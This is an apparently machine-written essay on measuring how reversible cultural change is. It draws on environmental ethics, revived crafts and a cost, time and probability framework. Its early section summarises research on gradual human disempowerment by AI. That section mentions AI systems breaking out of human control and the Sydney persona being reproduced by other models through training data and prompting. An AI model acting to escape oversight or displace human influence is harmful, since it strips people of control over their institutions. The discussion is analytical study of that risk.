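# Measuring degrees of reversibility in cultural change

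## Why ask how reversible a cultural change is

The reversibility of a cultural change is the degree to which people can return to an earlier condition after their beliefs, habits, skills or language have shifted. Arguments about irreversible change began earlier in environmental policy, where they usually concern a forest, a species or the climate. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, cites an American law requiring federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve, and complains that the idea "remains poorly defined". Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since applied the word to culture, where its meaning is still largely vague. They worry that AI systems could so alter what people believe, make and teach one another that nobody could later change it back. How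 alarming that is depends on how difficult a reversal would have to be, and how long it would have to take, for the change to count as irreversible.

### How culture passes from person to person

This report defines culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect how they behave. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues) takes this definition from the study of cultural evolution. It is narrower than some others. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites scholars who treat culture as the sum of all collective human experience, and others who think it cannot be measured. A cultural trait is a single piece of culture, such as a belief, practice, skill, norm, word or style. A recipe for rice pudding is a cultural trait, but a baby's liking for sweet things is not, because the baby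 did not learn it from anyone.

In a family that makes dumplings, one aunt adds ginger and a cousin uses wrappers from the shop, so several versions exist side by side. This is variation. A child copies the way her grandmother folds the dough and probably gets some of it wrong. This is transmission, and it often loses information. Over the years, most households switch to the cousin's version because it takes only twenty minutes. This is selection. Nobody decided to abandon the old fold, and the family may not notice for some time that only one person still knows it.

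A big shift in any of these processes can change a culture quickly. Brinkmann and colleagues cite Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China added a new variant to warfare, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived taste for classical ideals changed what people selected. They argue that intelligent machines now act on all of these processes at once. Recommender systems influence which songs, products and people users find. Chatbots pass on knowledge that a learner might once have got from a teacher. Machines also produce variants of their own. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, using at least one move that almost no human would have played. Professional players' decisions, as rated by a stronger program, had barely improved since 1950. After the match their quality rose abruptly, partly because players copied the machine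 and partly because they began to find new moves themselves.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) prompts the question of reversibility. It describes a slow process in which people hand over work and decisions to AI piece by piece, each time for a sensible local reason, until they retain little influence over the economy, the state or culture. Many other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as a system breaking out of human control.

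Their argument about culture starts from the premise that, until now, every idea, custom and story has needed human beings to carry it. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses, but the damage has been limited because a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to its rivals. People also steer culture on purpose, through schools, criticism and the moderation of what others publish.

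Earlier technologies left culture dependent on human thought. A printing press multiplies books, but people still have to write them and want to read them. AI, on this argument, is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. An ideology could then persist with few human believers, as long as AI systems kept repeating it, and the old limit on harm would no longer hold.

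People might go along with this because each step is attractive. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others, and AI-made stories and pictures are cheap and tailored to the individual. Once a good part of public conversation runs through AI, people who avoid it lose company and information. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about speed, because societies took decades to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation and would have less time to learn if culture changed faster.

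Their early example of a pattern that spreads with the help of machines is Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues grant that the harm was slight. The episode is evidence that a cultural pattern can reproduce partly through machines, but it doesn't show that people are losing control of culture.

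The conclusion of the wider argument is that the loss of human influence over society's main systems could become "effectively irreversible". Past regimes have revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still depended on human labour and obedience, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Those collapses were terrible, but they made recovery possible in a way that systems that no longer needed people would not. People also could not count on the state to rescue culture, because a government with the power to regulate AI-made culture also gains power over what its citizens see, and one funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to them.

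The argument is coherent, but it lacks the measure it most needs, which is one of irreversibility in culture. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to track, including the share of widely consumed content made by people and the depth of relationships between people and AI, and they ask where the tipping points lie. They don't estimate what it would take for people to regain influence once they had lost it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local and often rational acts of delegation. It reserves irreversibility for "extreme scenarios" and also offers no scale for measuring it.

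*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) goes further by proposing an index of human influence over culture. The index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1, which cover how much of the culture people consume is human-made, how far people control its distribution, how much of their social life they spend with other people, and how diverse the AI-made part is. It could show a decline in human influence, but it also wouldn't do much to measure how easily that decline could be reversed. For example, AI systems might supply half of the music people listen to in each of two towns. One town still has bands that play every week and a music teacher at the school, while the other's last music teacher retired thirty years ago. Both would get the same score for musical production, but the first could probably restore its human-made music within months.

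The index also covers only one of the things a society might want to regain. Influence over culture and the survival of particular traits don't always go together, as Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America shows. In some ways these cultures are more expressive than ever, with more elaborate traditional art and stronger ties between tribes, but they remain marginal within the states around them. Bringing back traditional art is very likely easier than regaining influence.

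Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society drifting towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and push back, so society's path might branch or reverse. This is a fair complaint, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and expect competition to displace those who resist. The two sides disagree about how probable a reversal is once the process is under way, and neither estimates that probability.

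### How a yes-or-no verdict fails

Sunstein shows how easily a plain verdict on whether a change is reversible comes out as "irreversible". Time runs one way, so every loss is permanent in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. A government can tear up a new highway, but it cannot go back and put the land to another use in the month when the road was there. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough. By that standard every cultural change in history has been irreversible, so the word doesn't help anyone decide which changes to worry about.

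Most cultural changes could be called reversible if nobody sets a budget for reversing them. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and that the question is how much a reversal would cost. People can restore even a lost forest, though sometimes at a prohibitive price. With two centuries and the income of a large state, they could probably revive almost any custom that had left a decent record. Some losses are beyond any budget. Sunstein's example is death, and the nearest thing in culture is a language whose last speaker died before anyone wrote it down or recorded it. Most changes fall somewhere between that and a fashion in hats, and calling them all "reversible" would hide how much harder some are to reverse than others.

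Whether a change has been reversed also depends on how the change is described. AI companies now usually adjust their public products so that Sydney does not appear. This more or less reverses the change for an ordinary customer, but not for anyone who looks at the training data or knows the right few lines to type.

Recent formal claims of irreversibility tend to depend on a cost or an assumption. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a threshold in the capacity of human institutions, below which the loss of human control locks in. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach it within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt some standard safeguards. These dates are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. An institution could in theory rebuild its lost expertise, but this would compete for money with crisis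 response and AI, so a rational institution would not fund it. The threshold is therefore economic. It is the point where rebuilding costs more than a certain kind of institution is willing to pay, and it would be different for a richer or more stubborn one.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI system does a task more cheaply than a given worker, after allowing for risk, the cheapest arrangement never goes back to that worker. The proof assumes that the worker's costs and the organisation's rules stay fixed, and that switching costs almost nothing. In practice, the costs and rules rarely both stay fixed for two decades. Retraining, a new regulation or a rise in the risks of using AI could bring the worker back, and the paper itself calls this irreversibility "not absolute".

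Time causes a similar problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against inferring that a loss is permanent because a society has not recovered by some arbitrary date. A failure to recover by 2060 should be reported as "failure to recover by 2060". Calling the loss permanent requires an account of why every realistic route back would stay shut. The paper is about civilisational collapse and disempowerment, but the same rule applies to the loss of a dialect or a craft.

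### Measuring the way back

Asking how reversible a cultural change is means estimating how much a return would cost, how long it would take and how likely it is to succeed. A return can take any route, and it counts if it reaches the earlier condition or something close enough to it. The estimate has to be made for a particular person or institution, since a ministry of education and a retired cook have very different resources.

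Suppose the whole family in the dumpling example now buys them frozen. While the grandmother is alive, a grandchild could relearn the old fold with some flour and a few weekends of practice, and would have perhaps a nine-in-ten chance of getting it right. Ten years after her death, the only record is a card that reads "fold as usual". The same grandchild might now need a year, several hundred dollars and much trial and error for a one-in-three chance of making something her relatives would recognise. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two situations is real. A yes-or-no verdict misses it, because the fold is recoverable in both cases by a generous standard and in neither by the standard of Jones's tennis example.

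For whole societies such estimates will be rough, and AI may make them rougher. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as AI tools get better at describing a culture's present state, forecasts of its future get worse, because the same models now also write, recommend and persuade within that culture. They present this as a playful analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and it is better read as a warning than as an established law. If they are right, the probability of a return will be harder to estimate than the effort and resources it would take, and any estimate will quickly go out of date.

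A reversible change can still be bad, and many changes that are very hard to reverse are ones nobody wants to undo. Professional Go almost certainly won't return to its 2015 standard, because thousands of players would have to forget what they have learned since. Much the same is true of the knowledge that germs cause disease. A change is worth worrying about only if it is for the worse and reasonably large. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. A false rumour about a vaccine, by contrast, may be easy to correct within a year and still kill people in the meantime. Whether to give something up to keep a change reversible, before anyone knows if they will want to reverse it, is a separate question that economists discuss as option value.

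People will not always agree on which changes are for the worse, and a change can itself alter how they judge it. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or made no sense to many past cultures. Sahoo, in *Memetic Capture*, goes further and argues that cultural change hides the losses it causes. People notice when they cannot find work, but they may not notice a cultural loss, because their culture shapes both what they want and whether they feel anything is missing. Sahoo reasons from how culture works and has no data on how often this happens. If the argument is right, though, a society might never try to reverse a change, even when doing so would be easy and likely to succeed.

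## What counts as returning to an earlier culture

Nobody can estimate how difficult or likely a return would be without first defining what would count as one. The target state is the earlier condition that people want to regain. In practice, it is a list of criteria for being close enough to that condition. People who disagree about whether a culture can recover often have different criteria in mind, so they reach different conclusions from the same facts.

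### Four targets for one craft

In an invented fishing village in 1900, most households wove creels, the willow baskets in which they carried herring to market. Plastic crates replaced the creels in the 1960s, and the last weaver died in 1985 without having taught anyone. Thirty years later, a retired schoolteacher borrowed an old creel from the county museum, worked out the weave over a winter of failed attempts, and started a Saturday class. Twenty people in the village can now make a creel. Four of them learned from the teacher's pupils and have never met the teacher. Has the craft come back?

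If returning to an earlier culture means producing the same objects, the basket-making tradition has returned, because a curator could not tell a new creel from an old one. A factory abroad that matched the weave would also pass this test, since it doesn't matter who made the baskets. For a language, the equivalent is a grammar book and a shelf of texts, which Hebrew never lost even when nobody spoke it at home.

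Anyone who picks the same function as the target has to say which function. Creels were for carrying fish, and the village never stopped carrying fish, so by that function nothing was lost in the 1960s and there is nothing to regain. But weaving creels also brought in money in winter, when the boats stayed in harbour, and plastic crates don't do that.

Suppose instead that people want the same practice, passed on from one person to another. Between 1985 and 2015 nobody in the village could weave a creel, so by this standard the craft was gone. It is now back, if only just, because some people have learned it from others who learned it from the teacher. A stricter target would require a transmission chain reaching back to the weavers of 1900, with each weaver having learned from an earlier one. No amount of money could achieve that, because the teacher learned from a basket. The new weavers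 may also not know what a finished basket doesn't show, such as when to cut the willow and how long to soak it.

The most demanding standard is that the craft has the same place in people's lives as it did before. In 1900 a child could weave by the age of ten, and creels were used to carry herring, so a badly made one could spill the fish on the road. Little depends on the creels made in the Saturday class, where a bad one is used as a plant pot. By this standard the craft has not returned, and ten more classes would do little to change that, because the herring trade is gone.

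Each of these verdicts is reasonable. A curator has good reason to care about the objects, and a weaver's granddaughter may care more about who taught whom. But it is misleading to measure one target and report on another, as a council would if it counted baskets and claimed to have saved a way of life. A village can also meet a demanding target and miss an easier one. If its households took up knitting for sale in winter, they might regain the shared work and the income without making any creels.

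### What other fields mean by "irreversible"

Environmental writers have used the word "irreversibility" in several ways, sometimes without noticing. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what kind of thing each applies to and whether it only describes a change or also evaluates it.

The leak of heat from a cup of tea into the room is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, because the heat won't return to the cup on its own. Saying so involves no judgement. But nearly everything that happens at the scale of everyday objects is irreversible in this sense, including Jones's afternoon of tennis, so it doesn't help us compare cultural changes.

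Doctors, by contrast, call nerve damage irreversible when no treatment will restore healthy function, so their judgment depends on an idea of what healthy function is. A patient whose broken leg has mended counts as recovered even though the bone is not quite as it was. Applied to culture, this standard comes close to requiring the same function as before. The analogy is limited because doctors mostly agree on what a leg is for, while people don't agree in the same way on what a religion or a dialect is for.

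In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, meaning money the investor cannot get back. Sunstein's examples are advertising and office equipment that sells second-hand for much less than it cost. A bank deposit is reversible. If the village went back to creels, part of its spending on crates and a cold store would be sunk. Sunk costs help to explain why people keep their current practices, but they don't settle whether a revived craft is the one that was lost.

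Sunstein argues that people who call the extinction of a species irreversible often mean that the species is qualitatively distinctive, so that nothing else can stand in for it and money does not measure its value properly. This doesn't make the species infinitely valuable. People spend limited sums on protecting tigers, as they do on visiting friends, without thinking of either as equivalent to the money spent.

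Compensating people for a cultural loss does not restore what they lost. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, borrow the example of a loaf of bread, which may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is no substitute for it. Similarly, a village that was paid generously for its lost craft might have no complaint left but would still not have the craft. Knowing that something is distinctive does not by itself settle what would have to be restored, because people may value different things about it. Sunstein mentions a wild river that people value for its origins and history, which an artificial watercourse would replace poorly. An angler who only wanted trout might be satisfied with the watercourse.

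Scientists often call changes reversible or irreversible without defining the terms. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that used the concepts substantively. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no definition, yet more than a quarter contained warnings or appeals to urgency. The review excluded research on combined social and ecological systems, so its percentage may not hold for studies of culture, although Buhr and colleagues consider the concepts underdeveloped in environmental social science as well.

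Existing definitions can differ even within one institution. In its fifth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. Its sixth assessment instead compares the recovery time with a "time scale of interest", which the reader can choose. If these definitions were applied to a society that dropped a habit in five years and took forty to pick it up again, the change would be irreversible by the older definition but reversible by the newer one for anyone concerned with the next century.

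### Whether a perfect copy is a return

The best-known argument against copies concerns sand dunes. A mining company wants to dig them up for minerals and promises to put them back afterwards, so that any loss of value will be temporary. Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), allows for the sake of argument that the company could do this perfectly. He still denies that the new dunes would have the full value of the old ones, because people value a wild place partly for how it came to be there.

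Elliot supports this mostly with examples from art. Someone expecting a Vermeer for his birthday receives an exact replica of one that no longer exists. He is disappointed, and telling him that nobody can see a difference doesn't help. If the owner of a real Vermeer had it secretly swapped for such a replica, he would lose something of value without knowing it. A delicate bone carving loses its appeal once its owner learns that the maker killed someone for the bone. In each case, two objects could look identical but differ in value because of their histories.

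Losin's *"Faking Nature": A Review* (1986) objects that forgery is a kind of deception, whereas restoration need not deceive anyone. This is true, but it answers only the charge of fakery, which the Saturday class could avoid by putting a date on its baskets. Losin also objects that people's valuing something doesn't prove that it is valuable. That may weaken Elliot's ethical argument, but it matters less for measurement. If the villagers want the original creels back, replicas don't meet that goal, whether or not the goal is wise.

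Another reply compares restoration with repair. Light, in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, discusses Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which an attacker damaged in 1972. The Vatican reattached as many of the broken pieces as it could and remade the rest from a plaster cast. Light borrows the philosopher Mark Sagoff's distinction between purist restoration, which only cleans a work and reattaches its own pieces, and integral restoration, which adds new ones. He accepts Sagoff's view that the added parts turn the statue into a joint work by Michelangelo and the curator. Purist restoration avoids this problem, and Light thinks some work on landscapes resembles it, such as removing introduced plants so that native ones can grow back.

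Both kinds of restoration occur in culture. Lifting a government ban on a dance people still know resembles purist restoration. The creel class is an integral restoration, because the teacher filled the gaps by guessing.

Elliot's argument also changes when applied to culture. By "natural" he means roughly "unmodified by human activity", which describes no culture. The value he places on continuity with the past still applies, but cultural practices have always kept their continuity by copying. The creel of 1900 was a copy of one from 1870, and nobody thought it was a fake. His case is therefore strong against passing off a replica as an old basket, but weak against a craft that people never stopped teaching. It has some force against the Saturday class because of the thirty-year gap.

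He also does not claim that a restoration is worthless. He imagines someone tricking a wilderness lover, first with plastic trees and then with a real forest replanted after strip-mining. The man is cheated both times, but the replanted forest is far better than the plastic one. This is a judgement of degree, and origin is only one of the values behind it.

### Traditions that only look old

A revival can also aim at a past that never existed. Hobsbawm's *Introduction* to *The Invention of Tradition*, a 1983 collection that the historian edited with Terence Ranger, begins with the public ceremonies of the British monarchy, which look ancient but in their modern form date from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Hobsbawm defines an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that instil values through repetition and so imply continuity with the past. Much of that continuity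 is fictitious. He argues that even a sincere revival will produce something new, because nobody needs to revive old ways that are still alive, and so a movement to bring them back is evidence of a break with the past.

The village might start an annual Creel Day, with a procession and a costume that no weaver ever wore. Within a generation, people could believe it was the old custom. A researcher who used Creel Day as the target state would then be measuring a return to a custom invented in about 2020.

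The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected to the way scholars used this idea. In a passage reproduced in The Arabist's *Some people have all the historical luck* (2004), he observes that when Europeans invented their traditions, everyone called it the Renaissance, but when other peoples do the same, observers call it decadent and fake. In *Two or three things that I know about culture* (1999), Sahlins prefers to speak of the inventiveness of tradition, and he defends peoples whose claims to a distinct culture scholars have dismissed too easily.

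He is right about the double standard, and the Renaissance is a good reason not to despise revivals, but it is a poor example of a return. Scholars recovered many ancient texts, and architects put temple fronts on Christian churches, but Florentines did not resume sacrifices to Jupiter. The Renaissance was a considerable success if measured by texts, but the place of those texts and temples in people's lives was far from what it had been in ancient Rome, which hardly anybody regrets.

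### Ways of life that nobody can re-enter

The English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that some ways of life could return at all, however good the records. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he calls an outlook a "real option" for a group if they already hold it or could go over to it. To go over to it, they must be able to live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. The life of a medieval samurai fails this test today. A man can buy the armour and train with the sword, but he has no lord to serve and nobody recognises his rank, so he would have to pretend.

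Williams also thought that members of one society could have a real option of adopting another society's way of life without the reverse being true. Some form of modern life has become a real option for members of surviving traditional societies, but their way of life is not a real option for most modern people, however nostalgic they are. If so, a change of outlook can be close to irreversible even when every object and text survives.

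One reply to Williams is that his test depends on circumstances, which can change. Secular adults do sometimes join strictly observant religious communities, and some stay for life. They can do this because the community teaches them and gives them a recognised place. The would-be samurai has no such community. This suggests that people can usually adopt an outlook while some group still lives by it, and that returning to it becomes much harder once the last such group has gone. Williams's argument also concerns whole outlooks, so it does not rule out learning a single practice, such as using the sword.

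Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) examines a real loss of this kind. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of the northern Great Plains, told his biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened". Lear takes the remark seriously. A Crow warrior could win honour by planting his coup-stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat behind it. After the United States confined the Crow to a reservation and ended war between the tribes, a man could still plant a stick, but it no longer counted as the same act. On Lear's reading, the Crow had lost the circumstances in which the act made sense, and practising it could not bring them back.

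Lear has similar doubts about the Sun Dance, which had been a prayer for success in war. The Crow gave it up in about 1875. When they took it up again in 1941, no living Crow remembered the steps, so they learned them from the Shoshone. By then the wars the dance had served were over. Lear asks whether the revived dance continued a sacred tradition or was a piece of nostalgia.

Joseph Medicine Crow's service in the Second World War is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that the old Crow acts of war had become meaningless. While fighting in Germany with the American army, he touched a living enemy, took an enemy's weapon, led a successful war party and stole a group of German horses. Those are the four deeds that traditionally make a Crow war chief, and the elders recognised them after he came home. The old acts could therefore still have meaning, at least while there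 were people who knew the rules and a war in which to apply them. But one man's deeds did not restore a society in which every boy grew up expecting to do the same.

Lear argues that Plenty Coups did not try to go back, but led the Crow towards a good life that he could not yet describe. Lear calls this radical hope. A people can recover in this way without returning to anything, and a measure of reversibility would miss that recovery.

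### Fixing the target before measuring

The triviality problem is that how someone describes the earlier culture can decide in advance whether it counts as having returned. The creel craft can never return if its description includes the particular families, willow beds and herring prices of 1900, but it was never lost if the description is only "people in the village make useful things by hand". Sunstein points out that a narrow enough description makes any act irreversible. Similarly, a broad enough one makes any change reversible. The formal scores used in AI safety research also depend on description, because somebody has to decide which states to distinguish.

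Pols and Romijn want a definition that avoids both results, and they do it by tying irreversibility to a particular party. A change is irreversible for that party if three things are true:

- The effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer.
- The party does not have, and cannot acquire, the means to undo them.
- The change has destroyed something that the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or created something that it has reason to consider without equivalent.

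When Tanzania's government leases land to foreign investors for 99 years, the change may be reversible for the country but irreversible for the farmers who worked the land. The definition handles time and resources well, but its last condition brings back the triviality problem, because a party devoted enough could find reasons to consider almost any detail irreplaceable. Pols and Romijn warn against treating every object as unique, but they don't say exactly which objects should count as unique.

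The practical remedy is to write down the target and its tolerance (how far the result may fall short and still count) before measuring anything. For example, Buhr and colleagues quote a 2022 climate-modelling paper by Schwinger and colleagues, who compared a simulated world that emits too much carbon and later removes the excess with one that never emitted the excess. Schwinger and colleagues count a feature of the climate as reversible if its average after the removal lies within its normal range in the comparison world.

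The village could do something similar. Suppose old parish surveys show that between 1880 and 1910 the number of households that wove creels varied between 60 and 90 out of 120. Sixty is a defensible minimum, because the villagers lived with that number and did not think their craft had disappeared. The Saturday class, with its twenty weavers, falls well short. This borrows only part of the climate method, because Schwinger and colleagues could run their comparison world on a computer, while nobody can rerun the village's history without plastic crates. Most crafts also lack such surveys.

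A tolerance can be definite even without good historical data. For the town whose last music teacher retired thirty years ago, the target might be one public performance a week by a local band and one teacher who takes beginners. Someone may object that this is too lenient and ask for ten bands, but they can still agree with whoever set the target on whether the town has met it.

Writing down the target first matters because the people involved often have an interest in the answer. Elliot's mining company offers restoration to get permission to dig, so it gains from a loose standard and would gain again from loosening it later. Opponents of a change are tempted to tighten it. A written target lets others see when someone has changed it, though it doesn't make either side impartial.

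The people who write the target also need to know what they are describing. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that even when something can be done to restore a loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough. The Crow elders could judge Medicine Crow's deeds because they knew what the deeds had meant. In the village, the last weaver could have told at a glance which of the new creels were any good. Since 1985, the only creel to compare them with has been the one in the museum.

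## Cost, time and probability of return

A village council that has set its target for the creel craft, say sixty weaving households, still has to estimate its chances of reaching it. Those chances depend on how much the council will spend and how long it will wait. The reversibility profile sets them out:

R(T, C) = P(return by time T, given spending of up to C by actor A)

T is the deadline, C is the budget, and A is the person or institution making the attempt. The profile is a set of probabilities, one for each combination of deadline and budget. The council's profile might include a 10% chance within five years for $100,000 and a 35% chance within twenty years for $1 million (these figures are invented). A larger budget or a later deadline cannot lower the probability, because the council can leave money unspent and a return in year four also meets a twenty-year deadline. If the council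 wants a return that lasts, the target must specify a duration, for example by requiring sixty households to weave for ten years running. Otherwise a craft that collapses when the grant runs out would count as a success.

The profile names an actor because a change that one party cannot undo may be easy for another to undo. Pols and Romijn call a change locally irreversible if some group cannot reverse it but others could. For example, a minority usually cannot repeal a law that harms it, but the government can. They call a change universally irreversible if humanity as a whole could not meaningfully reverse it.

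### Money, labour and what people give up

The town whose last music teacher retired thirty years ago might spend $60,000 once on instruments and a practice room, and perhaps $50,000 a year on a teacher for as long as it wanted lessons. To add the two costs, the town can work out what sum, invested today, would pay the salary for ever. At 4% interest this is $50,000 ÷ 0.04, or $1.25 million, about twenty times the initial spending. If pupils' fees covered the salary after ten years, the town would need to invest only about $406,000. The cost of a return therefore depends heavily on whether the practice can eventually support itself.

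Who pays also matters. If parents pay for the lessons, poorer children may drop out, and the town may never find enough players for a band. If the council pays, people who dislike brass music share the bill and may vote to end the funding.

People also give things up when they return to an old practice. An hour spent on the trombone can't be spent on football, and a village that went back to creels would lose crates that are light, washable and slow to rot. These losses are part of the cost even though they involve no payment.

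Analysts of nuclear disarmament, who want to make rearmament as hard as possible, also define its cost broadly. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, include money, equipment, time, the risk of detection and international punishment. For cultural change it is better to leave time out of the cost, because the profile already has a deadline and including time would count a long wait twice.

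### How long a return takes

Suppose ten villages lose the same craft. Four regain it, after 6, 10, 14 and 40 years, and the other six never do. The average time to return across all ten is infinite, as it would be if even one village never regained the craft. Likewise, the expected waiting time in a forecast is infinite if there is any chance that a return will never happen, whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the mean is useless for comparing such changes.

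The median time among successes is more informative. For the four villages it is 12 years, halfway between 10 and 14, and the one very slow village hardly affects it. But the median can mislead on its own. If the village that took 40 years had failed instead, the median would have fallen to 10 years, so returns would look faster even though fewer villages had succeeded. A report that gives the median should also give the share of attempts that succeeded.

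A study that includes many recent changes would make returns look faster than they are. If a village lost its craft in 2015, for example, any return so far must have been quick. Researchers should count villages that haven't revived the craft as not having returned yet, and report how long they have observed them.

Researchers also need to state whether they count time from the loss or from the start of the work to reverse it. In the village that lost its last weaver in 1985, the schoolteacher worked out the weave in one winter, thirty years after the loss. One winter is the better guide to how hard the work was, but the village went without creels for closer to thirty years.

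### Trying and succeeding

The profile assumes that the actor makes the attempt. Whether people will in fact reverse a change also depends on whether anyone tries:

P(return) = P(someone tries) × P(success if they try)

This leaves out returns that nobody aims for, such as a fashion that drifts back by itself. Where those are likely, their probability has to be added.

Engineers who bury radioactive waste make a similar distinction. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) defines retrievability as the ability in principle to recover waste from a deep repository, and retrieval as actually taking it out. National programmes that provide for this aim only to keep retrieval feasible, assuming that future generations will have the means and the wish to do it.

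Two traditions can have the same probability of return for different reasons. A country might have excellent films of an old dance that interests almost no one. If there is a 5% chance that anyone tries to revive it and an 80% chance that an attempt would succeed, the probability of a return is 4%. Another community might long to recover its funeral songs but have no recordings. With an 80% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance of success, the probability of a return is also 4%. Because the obstacles differ, better archives would do little to bring back the dance, and a publicity campaign would do little to bring back the songs.

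The two chances also affect each other, because people are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. If twenty villages lose a craft, five try to revive it and four of those succeed, the success rate among attempts is 80%. That is not a safe estimate for the other fifteen, because some of them probably didn't try for lack of old creels to copy or anyone who cared enough to teach.

The chance that people will try to reverse a change can also shift much faster than the chance that they will succeed. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, observe that public opposition to nuclear weapons helps to keep a disarmed state disarmed, but that a new leader or a serious threat could reverse that opinion. The main remaining obstacles would then be technical and financial. Political will can return within weeks, while factories and trained staff take years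 to replace. In culture, too, people may suddenly want to reverse a change long after those who could have helped have died.

### Why a single score is not enough

Suppose a national government wants to be able to undo a spelling reform and the loss of a regional style of singing. Reversing the spelling reform would take five years and cost $10 billion, mostly for textbooks, signs and retraining, and would certainly work. Reviving the singing style would take thirty years and cost $0.1 billion, with a 60% chance of success that extra money would not improve. These invented figures give the following chances of a return.

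| Budget | Deadline | Spelling | Singing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 years | 0% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 40 years | 0% | 60% |
| $20 billion | 10 years | 100% | 0% |
| $20 billion | 40 years | 100% | 60% |

A government with little money but plenty of time would find the loss of the singing style easier to reverse, while a rich government in a hurry would find the spelling reform easier. Neither change is therefore more reversible overall. One change is more reversible than another only if its probability of reversal is at least as high for every budget and deadline, and higher for some.

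A government could still combine the three measures into one score, for example by multiplying the value of a return by its probability and subtracting the cost. If each return is worth $20 billion, the spelling reform scores 20 − 10 = 10 and the singing style scores 0.6 × 20 − 0.1 = 11.9. If each is worth $30 billion, the spelling reform scores higher, with 20 against 17.9. The two changes tie at a value of $24.75 billion.

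The order also depends on how much people mind waiting. Suppose the government still values each return at $20 billion but discounts future benefits by 3% a year and pays the costs at the start. The value of the spelling reform's return falls to about $17.3 billion and its score to about 7.3. The singing style's return is thirty years away and only 60% likely, so its expected value falls to about $4.9 billion and its score to about 4.8. The spelling reform now scores higher. Discounted reachability, a score from AI safety research, also requires choosing how heavily to count delay.

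Scores that combine cost, time and probability of return can help a government decide what to do, provided that it states the weights. A ranking published without the weights depends on an opinion about how much money, time and risk matter, and readers cannot check that opinion.

### When removing the cause is not enough

Hysteresis is the condition in which removing the cause of a change is not enough to undo it. It is common where people benefit from doing what others do, as with greetings, spellings and which side of the road they drive on.

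In a small model, the many people of a town greet strangers with either a bow or a handshake. They meet at random, and when two people use the same greeting, each gains the equivalent of $1. Ten per cent always bow, another 10% always shake hands, and the remaining 80% choose whichever greeting earns them more. At the start, that 80% all bow.

When the flexible 80% of the town bow, a handshake succeeds in only one meeting in ten, so it is worth 10 cents on average, while a bow is worth 90. An employer who wants people to shake hands has to offer a bonus of more than 80 cents each time. The flexible 80% then switch, and a handshake becomes worth 90 cents even without the bonus, so the employer can stop paying and nobody will go back. To restore the bow, someone would have to fine people more than 80 cents for each handshake. With any bonus or fine below 80 cents, the town keeps whichever greeting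 it already has.

The gap between the thresholds depends on how many people never change. If 30% of the town always bowed and 30% always shook hands, the greeting would flip at a bonus of 40 cents and flip back at a fine of 40 cents. A sizeable minority that keeps the old convention therefore makes a return cheaper, even if it never grows.

Hysteresis also makes it hard to tell what people want. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler warn in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that a norm may not reflect people's current attitudes. Most of the town might now prefer bowing and still shake hands, because each person expects everyone else to.

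### An experiment on committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. If the names matched, both gained ten cents. If not, both lost ten cents, though no total could fall below zero. Players then saw their partner's answer and moved on to another random partner, without knowing how large the group was.

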